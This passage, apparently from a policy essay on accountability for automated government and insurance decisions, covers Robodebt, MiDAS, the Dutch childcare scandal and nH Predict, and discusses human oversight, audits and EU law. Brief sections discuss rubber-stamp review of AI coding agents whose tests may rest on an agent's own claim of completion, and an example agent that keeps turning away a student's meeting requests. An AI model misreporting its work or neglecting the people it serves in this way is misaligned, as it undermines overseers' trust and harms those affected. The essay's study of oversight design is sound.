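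| December 2016 – January 2017 | Welfare groups and the press report false debts | Ministers defend the scheme and attack its critics |
| Early 2017 | The ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asks whether the scheme is legal | Officials give him an untrue explanation, and his report says the debts are accurate |
| By mid-2018 | Members of an appeals tribunal rule that averaging alone can't prove a debt | Human Services corrects the individual cases and goes on averaging |
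| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advise in a draft that averaging is not permitted | Nobody has the draft finalised or acts on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, gives similar advice | In November the government stops raising debts on averages alone |

Complaints achieved so little because people who persisted could get their own debts cancelled without changing the rule for everyone else. A person who understood her debt well enough to appeal to the tribunal could win, but the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, and the department neither appealed against them nor applied them to anyone else. When a woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero in the hope of ending the case.

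In *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Shorten compared the evidence of those in charge to a nursery rhyme. Scott Morrison, who had approved the proposal's development as minister and later became prime minister, blamed Social Services. Social Services blamed Human Services, whose leaders blamed other people in Human Services. This is very close to Arendt's rule by nobody, except that the commission didn't accept the blame-shifting. It found that Morrison had failed in his responsibility to make sure cabinet understood the plan and that the plan was lawful.

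At the same press conference, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the scheme had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 526,000 people. The government eventually refunded or cancelled nearly all of it, including A$746 million that about 381,000 people had already paid. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the scheme pursued them.

### What happened to those in charge

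In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former public servants had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. It named two, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, both former heads of Human Services. Campbell had restarted averaging in August 2017 when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be wrong. Leon had misrepresented the department's legal position to the ombudsman. The commission could not punish them because both had left the service. For the next five years, they must disclose the findings if asked when they seek government work. The commission recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for the four who were still public servants.

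The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) took longer. NACC (2026) announced on 11 March that two of the six people the royal commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions made during its investigation can't be used in a criminal trial. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* notes that the NACC held all its hearings in private.

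Compensation has been more substantial. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge approved a settlement of A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. An earlier settlement of A$112 million did not account for what the royal commission later uncovered. The new payments are due before the end of the year, and AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says the government planned a law to exempt them from tax.

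### MiDAS

Michigan had made much the same mistake two years earlier, in 2013, when its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described a process that ran without human involvement. The software flagged a discrepancy, sent the claimant a questionnaire, used fixed rules to decide whether she had committed fraud, and began collecting the money from her wages and tax refunds.

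Under one of those rules, the software found that a claimant had committed fraud if she didn't return the questionnaire, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). It did the same if she ticked certain answers. MiDAS also averaged income, spreading a claimant's earnings for a quarter over every week of it, as vLex's *Cahoo v. Sas Inst* explains. Someone who worked for the first six weeks of a quarter and then claimed benefits would seem to have been paid all along. Because of a fault in importing data, the system also often accused people without having all the information it needed, Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports.

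In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman, who had drawn unemployment benefits for about six months, that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested online within the deadline, but the office that hears such cases sent his protest back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. The agency did not review what he had sent until September 2015, when it concluded that he had been entitled to the benefits all along. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes his case and that of Teddy Broe, who was charged more than $8,000 and said he never received the agency's first messages.

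Others could not protest in time because they didn't know what they were accused of. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency failed to give people proper notice in 2014.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud before the agency stopped letting it decide alone in August 2015. The state reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% of those it reviewed were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reviewed 14,454 of them by May 2017 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged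 the claimant's wages over a quarter.

Cases involving staff had far fewer errors, though they may have been different kinds of case. But nearly half of the accusations in those cases were still wrong, which is dreadful, and the staff were evidently using the same averages as the software.

The claimants sued the agency, some of its employees and two contractors that had helped to build MiDAS. The federal court dismissed the claims against several of the individuals early, but in 2022 Michigan's highest court held that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to fair treatment. It also held that the state could be liable for what its agents did. Two years later another court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr,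 2024). MiDAS had wrongly accused 20,000 or more.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, people made the final decisions about childcare benefits. The tax authority paid parents the benefit in advance and later checked whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications officials should examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model treated lacking Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials who received a high-scoring file were not told why it had scored highly.

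The officials then applied a harsh rule under which a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole benefit. Suppose a year's childcare cost €10,000, of which the state paid €9,000. A mother who could prove she had paid €800 of her €1,000 share, but not the other €200, could get a bill for €9,000.

This system also drew early warnings. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authority, wrote that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. The national ombudsman reached a similar conclusion that summer. Parents who went to court usually lost, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

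A parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), criticised the ministers, the tax authority, the parliament that had passed the law, and the judges. The government resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the election two months later and he stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because Dutch law protects the state from prosecution for carrying out its public tasks. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, but the money stayed within the state.

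### One denial by nH Predict

American insurers used naviHealth's nH Predict software to estimate how long older patients would need nursing home care after leaving hospital. It compared each patient with records of millions of earlier patients. *Denied by AI* (2023), by the STAT journalists Casey Ross and Bob Herman, describes the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. The software estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. According to her medical notes, she was in severe pain and could not dress or use the bathroom without help.

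Two people were normally involved before an estimate like this led to a refusal. A case manager followed the patient's progress and passed the file on when the predicted date approached. A doctor employed as a medical director then had to approve the refusal. Either could have said the patient needed longer.

A later STAT investigation explains why case managers might not ask for more time. By 2023 naviHealth belonged to UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, and managers wanted patients' stays to be within 1% of the predicted length. For an estimate of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. Even if the target applied to the average across a caseload, a case manager who gave one patient an extra week would have to shorten other patients' stays to meet it. Former employees said those who missed the target risked losing their jobs. If a case manager never asked for more time, the medical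 director would see a file that already pointed towards refusal.

Walter appealed, and after more than a year a judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and awarded her the cost of more than three weeks' care. By then she had spent her savings. Patients who sued UnitedHealth in 2023 say that more than 90% of appealed refusals are overturned, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure can't be applied to all refusals. With so few appeals, nobody outside the company can say how many patients it wrongly refused.

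UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict only guides care and that doctors make the coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge let the patients pursue their claim that the company had broken its contract, which promised decisions by medical staff. The judge dismissed most of their other claims.

### Whether the systems were efficient

Robodebt was very inefficient, if efficiency means more correct decisions for the same time and money. The budget package that contained it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The royal commission estimated that Robodebt saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind up, a net loss of A$565 million. The 2026 settlement roughly doubles that loss. SBS News gives a total cost of more than A$2.4 billion, but this seems to be the sum of the two settlements and the refunded and cancelled debts, which the government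 was never entitled to collect.

The old manual reviews were probably better value. They concentrated on the files with the largest discrepancies, and the commission thought they had already recovered most of the money worth recovering. MiDAS, which cost $47 million, did no better. The state later chose a $78 million replacement, according to Bridge Michigan.

nH Predict may well have been profitable. If an insurer stops paying for 100 patients too early and only one of them appeals, it keeps most of the savings even if it loses the appeal. But the patients or their families then pay for the care, or the patients go without it. That is efficient only if nobody counts what happens to them.

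Neither Robodebt nor MiDAS was accurate, so people who judge decisions by their results would have condemned both as readily as Tasioulas would. For the same reason, these cases can't show that an accurate system is bad when no one answers for it. They are better evidence for a practical worry about judging decisions by results, which is that organisations often have a reason not to look for their own mistakes.

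### A bad rule and willing officials

Making an official responsible for each decision might not have helped. In 2015, before the online system, Human Services ran a manual version of Robodebt in which staff relied on the same totals from employers when people didn't respond. A clerk who divides A$13,000 by 26 fortnights gets the same A$500 as the software. In the Dutch case, identifiable officials still sent parents ruinous bills.

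Automation increased the scale of Robodebt and removed the compliance officer who might have phoned an employer and learned that the woman in the example had stopped working in December. That officer was useful because she looked for evidence, whether or not anyone would have blamed her for a mistake.

*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI (2021)* argues that people facing any serious decision by the state should be able to explain their case, have a human being judge it, receive reasons and appeal. Robodebt's victims could appeal, but their debt notices did not explain the sums, so they had little idea what to appeal against. The Dutch parents had human decision-makers and courts, but neither helped them much until the judges changed their reading of the law. All four protections together would probably have saved many people, although human judgment offers little protection when the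 person faithfully applies a bad rule.

The officials were accountable to ministers who wanted savings, and the royal commission was struck by how far public servants would go to oblige them. Tetlock expects accountability to do little for judgement when people know the wishes of those they answer to, as these officials did. The case managers at naviHealth were also accountable, for meeting a target. Neither group faced comparable pressure from the people who would lose money or care.

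Better accountability to those people might have mattered most after the mistakes came to light. If the tribunal had published its rulings, or if officials had told the ombudsman the truth in 2017, Robodebt might have ended more than two years earlier. Better accountability might also have prevented the scheme, since an official who expected to defend averaging in public would have had a strong reason to include it in the cabinet papers. That is plausible, but harder to establish than the effect on how long the scheme lasted.

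### Nobody responsible, or nobody punished

Robodebt doesn't look like a responsibility gap. Government lawyers had questioned averaging before the scheme began, ministers and senior officials had the power to stop it, and investigators later found that particular people had misled others about it. Ministers came close to agency laundering when they defended the debts as accurate, but they were still responsible, and the commission could establish that.

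The other cases differ in how easily blame settles on anyone:

| System | People who could have prevented the harm | What happened by the latest date known |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Ministers and the heads of two departments | Adverse findings against ministers and officials, some sanctions, no referral to prosecutors by the NACC (March 2026) |
| MiDAS | Agency managers and perhaps contractors | The state paid, and the court dropped several individuals from the case (January 2024) |
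| Dutch childcare benefits | Ministers, tax officials, members of parliament and judges | The government resigned, and prosecutors opened no investigation (2021) |
| nH Predict | Managers who set the targets, and medical directors | A contract claim against the company was going ahead (February 2025) |

The Dutch case comes closest to a responsibility gap. Parliament wrote a strict law, the tax authority read it strictly, and the court approved that reading, so each could blame the others. But the tax authority could have asked for less, and the court could have read the law differently, as it did in 2019. This looks more like several institutions sharing the blame than like nobody being to blame.

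It is harder to hold anyone responsible for some of MiDAS's individual errors. A programmer may not have foreseen that a fault in importing data would make a particular claimant look like a fraudster. But the agency's managers let the software issue fraud accusations for almost two years without checking whether they were right, and they needed no special foresight to see the danger in treating an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud.

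These cases don't disprove Matthias's argument about learning machines. Robodebt used simple division, and MiDAS followed rules that people had written. Only the Dutch model is known to have learned from data, and it selected files for officials to review but did not set the amounts they demanded. A harm caused by something a system learned from data, despite careful testing, would be a much better test of whether responsibility can disappear.

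The difference can be hard for victims to see. In the announcement, the commissioner did not name 10 of the 12 Australian public servants who broke the code of conduct, partly to give them a chance to restore their careers and to avoid punishments out of proportion to what they had done. A woman who received a false debt notice can know that these people were responsible but not know whom to ask why it happened.

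## How to design a system for which someone can answer

If the false debt notice had carried an official's name, the woman who received it would have known whom to write to, but that might not have helped her. An official who had never seen the file and couldn't cancel the debt would have had little to tell her, and it would have been unfair to blame him.

### What an answerable official needs

Suppose the ministry appoints an official, Nadia, to check the automated aid office's refusals. To explain a refusal, she has to understand what the software takes into account and where it tends to go wrong, and she needs time to read the file. If she finds a mistake but can't reverse the refusal, she can only apologise for a decision that isn't hers. And if her manager marks her down whenever she overrules the software, she'll be reluctant to reverse refusals even when she has the power to.

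Nadia can therefore fairly answer for a refusal only if she has understanding, time, and the authority to change or stop the decision, and doesn't have to fear a penalty for using that authority. These requirements adapt the usual conditions for blame, which are control and foresight, to office work. In a 2024 paper on effective human oversight, Sarah Sterz and colleagues gave a similar list but added that overseers need the right intentions. An official who doesn't care whether applicants get their money could have plenty of time and still sign whatever the software produced.

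Nadia may also have only partial authority. If she can reverse a refusal but not change the income rule, she can answer for the refusal, but the minister must answer for the rule. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) takes this principle from a 2023 paper by Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who argued that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control a system.

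### Meaningful human control

Nadia needs what campaigners against autonomous weapons call "meaningful human control". The British group Article 36 argued that people must keep this control over the use of force, and many governments agreed. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, noted that nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant, so engineers and lawmakers didn't know how to apply it.

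Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their theory on work by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the way they decided on it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia may fail the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the way people decide, and turn these conditions into two requirements for the machine and the people around it.

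The first is tracking, which means that the system has to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. An engineer can test this by asking what the system would have done if those facts or reasons had been different. The aid office's software should pay an applicant if her income is below the limit and refuse her if it is above. If parliament decided that rent paid by a relative no longer counted as income, the software's decisions should change too. Robodebt failed to respond to the facts because it averaged people's income without regard to when they had earned it.

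The second requirement is tracing. At least one person who helps to design or use the system must understand both what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that commanders will allow for them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. They think this leaves a responsibility gap. The aid office would have the same gap if the supplier's engineers knew that the software handled irregular earnings badly but the minister who had accepted responsibility for it didn't.

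A system can meet both requirements without a person approving each decision. People can also keep control by changing where a machine operates, for example by giving driverless cars their own lanes so that they never meet a cyclist. The aid office could similarly send every applicant with irregular earnings to an official. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes meaningful human control as a property of a whole organisation and its technology, from design to later review, and not just of a human in the loop.

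A system isn't good just because someone controls it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it. A minister who orders software that refuses every doubtful case has meaningful control of it too. Their theory also doesn't settle whose reasons the system should track, and an applicant would much rather it tracked the legal reasons for helping her than the minister's reasons for saving money.

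### Twenty-one reviewers

A ministry might try to secure control by having an official approve every decision. If its software makes 2,000 decisions a day and each takes five minutes to check, that is about 167 hours of work a day, which would take 21 people working eight hours each without a break.

| What officials check | At 5 minutes each | At 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 decisions | 21 reviewers | 84 reviewers |
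| Only the refusals (about 420) | 5 reviewers | 18 reviewers |

If the ministry employs five people to check all 2,000 decisions a day, each has 72 seconds per decision. They can still click "approve" on every one, but most of them will be approving files they haven't properly read.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe this problem in software companies where AI agents write code and a human has to approve each change. They compare the number of decisions that need approval in a given time with the number that people can meaningfully check. The five reviewers have 2,000 decisions to approve each day and can meaningfully check 480. When the gap is this large, the reviewer has the authority to approve a change but not the capacity to understand it, and nobody else has both. If the change causes damage, the reviewer points to the automated tests, which may rely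 on the agent's statement that it has finished.

Companies often respond to a failure by adding more automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar think this makes the problem worse, because reviewers who are short of time will look at the test results instead of the code. An approval looks the same in the records whether or not the reviewer understood what she was approving, so this change is hard to see.

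They argue, without measuring it, that review stops working altogether beyond some threshold, but it might just get gradually worse. The Colorado social workers had only minutes for each report and still seemed to do better than software alone. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on where the threshold is, and few people could judge a benefits claim in 72 seconds.

Romanchuk and Bondar see three options. An organisation can limit the number of decisions to what its people can check, which gives up much of the speed of automation. It can make someone responsible for batches of decisions or for the whole system. Or it can let the system act alone and treat the results as the organisation's liability, though they admit that no individual is then responsible for any particular decision.

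The first option may take less work than it seems to, because some decisions need less attention than others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five questions for deciding how much software may do alone: how serious the consequences are, whether people can reverse them, how urgent the decision is, how easily someone can verify it, and whether anyone is trying to fool the system. A ministry that worried most about wrongful refusals could let the software pay people without review and have its five officials check only the refusals, at five minutes each. Undeserved payments would then go unchecked, and applicants might learn to exploit that.

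The original aid office doesn't have this problem. It handles 10,000 applications a year, or about 40 per working day, so two officials could spend 20 minutes on each.

### Testing the reviewers

A ministry also needs to know whether its reviewers are checking the system's proposals. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make suggests that people who approve 99% of what an AI system proposes are probably rubber-stamping it. Another executive calls an override rate near zero a warning sign.

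A reviewer's high approval rate is a reasonable warning sign but a poor test. If only 20 of the 1,920 refusals made by the aid office's software are wrongful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the refusals. A manager who disliked that figure might push her to overrule correct decisions.

A better test would be to plant mistakes and count how many Nadia finds. Ghanem also suggests comparing how often a checker misses planted mistakes with how often she misses the software's own, a method intended mainly for AI models that check one another's code. If Nadia misses 20% of the mistakes an auditor plants but 60% of the software's own, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that her mistakes were independent of the software's. A high ratio would suggest that she tends to get the same things wrong as the software, or that its verdict is influencing her. Ghanem points out that people who see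 a machine's answer before forming their own view are no longer an independent check. The ministry could therefore ask Nadia to decide some cases before she sees the software's answer.

### Answering for a whole system

The second way out is to make someone responsible for the whole system. She can't read every file, so most of her work comes before and after the decisions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work for AI agents that take many small steps. The person in charge writes down the rules, the values behind them, and when the agent must stop and ask. After the agent has worked within those limits, she compares the record of what it did with what she wrote, and revises her instructions.

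In one example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent repeatedly declines a student's requests for meetings, each time because something else looks more urgent, until the student has no supervision. No single reply looks wrong, and approving every reply herself would defeat the purpose of having an agent. But she could have told the agent that students' requests are not low priority, or noticed the pattern by checking whom it had turned away.

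Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's standard of strict answerability, under which she must answer to the student even if her instructions were reasonable. She may also deserve blame if she wrote the instructions or checked the results carelessly. If her instructions were good but the agent didn't follow them, its supplier must answer too. Baum and colleagues argue that organisations should postpone using a high-risk agent if nobody can make it overseeable in this way.

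They acknowledge that the instructions and inspections could become "oversight theatre", and that an organisation must treat the overseer's time as non-negotiable. Nadia's four conditions therefore still apply to a system's owner, but the owner needs the time at different moments.

An owner also needs a practical way to stop the system. Ghanem says three things should stay with people: setting the specification, the authority to halt, and accountability. Halting the aid office's software would leave thousands of people waiting for money unless the ministry had kept enough trained officials to take over. Without that backup, an owner would hesitate to halt the system, even if nobody threatened to punish her for it.

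### What each design gives the applicant

The owner could tell a refused applicant why the rules are as they are and what she had done to catch mistakes. She might know nothing about that applicant's file. Other designs have different strengths:

| Design | What it secures | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every case | Someone who has considered this applicant | When files arrive faster than people can read them |
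| A named owner can halt the system | Someone who answers for the rules and can stop a widespread failure | She may know little about one refusal |
| Applicants can appeal to a person | A fresh look at the file | Most people may not appeal |
| Each decision comes with reasons | Something specific to dispute | The stated reasons may not be the real ones |
| Outsiders can audit the records | Error figures that include people who never complained | It is slow, and may never reach a particular applicant |

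Appeals and audits work much better together. Suppose the software sends 2,050 refusals a year, and 150 are wrong. If a tenth of those 150 people appeal and all of them win, 15 get their money and 135 don't. An auditor who spent 20 minutes on each of 300 randomly chosen refusals would find about 22 mistakes in 100 hours. If most of those 22 people had irregular earnings, the owner could suspend refusals for everyone with irregular earnings and reopen the earlier ones, which would help many people who had never appealed.

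The auditor can't tell whether anyone read the file from a log that shows only who clicked "approve", so the system should also keep the evidence the reviewer saw and record how long the reviewer spent on it. Someone outside the ministry should choose the sample, because the ministry has a reason to prefer files that look good.

I would not expect applicants to need every design in the table.

### Green's criticism

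Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms. Much of that research suggests that people rely on software too readily and often make decisions worse when they overrule it. Green concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require.

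He also argued that the policies make bad software easier to defend. An agency can tell its critics that an official has the final say, and the official takes the blame if something goes wrong. The experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues support part of this, since people rated decisions as fairer when a human had looked at the algorithm's recommendation, even if only barely.

In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) makes a related complaint that he calls the "oversight fallacy". By the time a reviewer sees a result, other people have decided what the software should aim for and which data it should use. Nadia might correctly find that every refusal follows the income rule and never learn that the rule itself is the problem. Santoro wants governments to set limits before they deploy a system, including what it may optimise, when it must refer a case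 to a person, and when someone must shut it down.

Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

Others defend a role for people despite this evidence. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person can do more than correct errors. She can give reasons, treat an applicant with dignity or deliberately slow a process down, so lawmakers should say which of these they want from her. Johann Laux, one of Baum's co-authors, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated, but thinks institutions can be designed to allow for this, much as democracies divide power among officials who aren't fully trusted.

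The Colorado trial also shows that people can add something useful. Green could welcome that result, because it is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. He and the defenders of oversight disagree more about what an agency should do without such evidence. Green would make it wait, which does little harm if the existing officials do the job equally well. Waiting does more harm if a backlog leaves people without money, and a ministry might then reasonably start with a small trial and random audits.

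### European data protection law

In several countries, the legal rules for a decision depend on who or what made it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it seems an organisation could easily avoid the article by adding a human signature at the end.

The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The bureau said that it only calculated scores and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower could be left without an explanation from either company, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the bureau wouldn't have to. By the same reasoning, a ministry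 whose officials nearly always followed the software might not escape Article 22 by having them sign the letters.

Article 22 allows automated decisions if a contract requires them, if the person explicitly consents, or if a national or EU law authorises them with suitable safeguards. The law that created the aid office could therefore permit automated refusals. If the basis is a contract or consent, people have the right to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

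They are also entitled to an explanation they can use. In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that giving the customer a complex formula was not enough. A company might do better to explain how different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to the question Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use to test tracking.

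The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 to set out when organisations may automate a decision. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that member states have agreed a negotiating position on the wider package of changes. Talks with the European Parliament can't begin until its members agree their own position, so the existing article still applies.

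### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act will add duties for people who build and use high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists some systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk, and software that decides who gets state aid is a clear example.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a supplier to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it. Baum and colleagues explain that a separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

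Article 14 covers understanding and authority reasonably well, but it doesn't specify how long an overseer should have for each case or prohibit her employer from penalising her for disagreeing with the system. A ministry could buy software that lets Nadia stop the system, but give her only 72 seconds to review each file.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Separate confirmation is important because Skitka's two-person crews missed as many events as people working alone.

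None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says lawmakers delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and advises companies not to expect another delay.

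Systems already in use on the start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. If the ministry switched on its software in November 2027, applicants might wait almost three years for the protection of Article 14.

### A letter that was not a decision

In 2014, the Australian tax office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter saying he could settle his debt, including interest, by paying about A$839,000. He paid, but the office later said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest. An official had typed some details into a template, and a computer had generated the letter. Pintarich lost his court case because no human had decided to offer him those terms.

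In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three Federal Court judges held that the letter was not a decision to cancel the interest. They said a decision required someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it, and nobody had reached such a conclusion. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, disagreed. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, and that officials shouldn't be able to disown a letter like this one.

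In SCHUFA, the European court treated a computer-calculated number as a decision, while the Australian court found no decision in a letter setting out what a man should pay. Kerr's view seems fairer to someone who relied on the letter. If the majority's reasoning applied widely, a government could make its automated refusals harder to challenge by having no person involved in making them.

Australian lawmakers have often avoided the problem by treating a computer's decision as an official's. Social security law does this, so a person refused a benefit can appeal the decision. But this rule doesn't give the official any understanding of the case or time to consider it.

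The Robodebt royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with plain explanations, a clear route to review, and published rules that independent experts could examine. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. The government consulted on a framework in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to privacy law will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies that they use personal information in automated decisions with significant effects. These disclosures will not include the reasons for a decision against a particular person.

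### Talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group that meets in Geneva works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Its task was to draft elements of a possible agreement for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to three, but it called for more consultations, not a ban.

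Negotiators have disagreed about wording as well as about whether to have a binding treaty. Some prefer "appropriate human judgement" to "meaningful human control", and the Geneva group has combined the two in its drafts as "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

The wording raises the same choice that the ministry faces, between approving individual cases and taking responsibility for a system. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda, a military lawyer, thinks commanders can keep enough control by following NATO's targeting procedures before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can come earlier, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would have to consider first, including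 whether civilians are nearby, whether staff could deactivate the weapon immediately, and whether the enemy could take over its software. A general who has to approve many such weapons at once could run out of time, as Nadia does.
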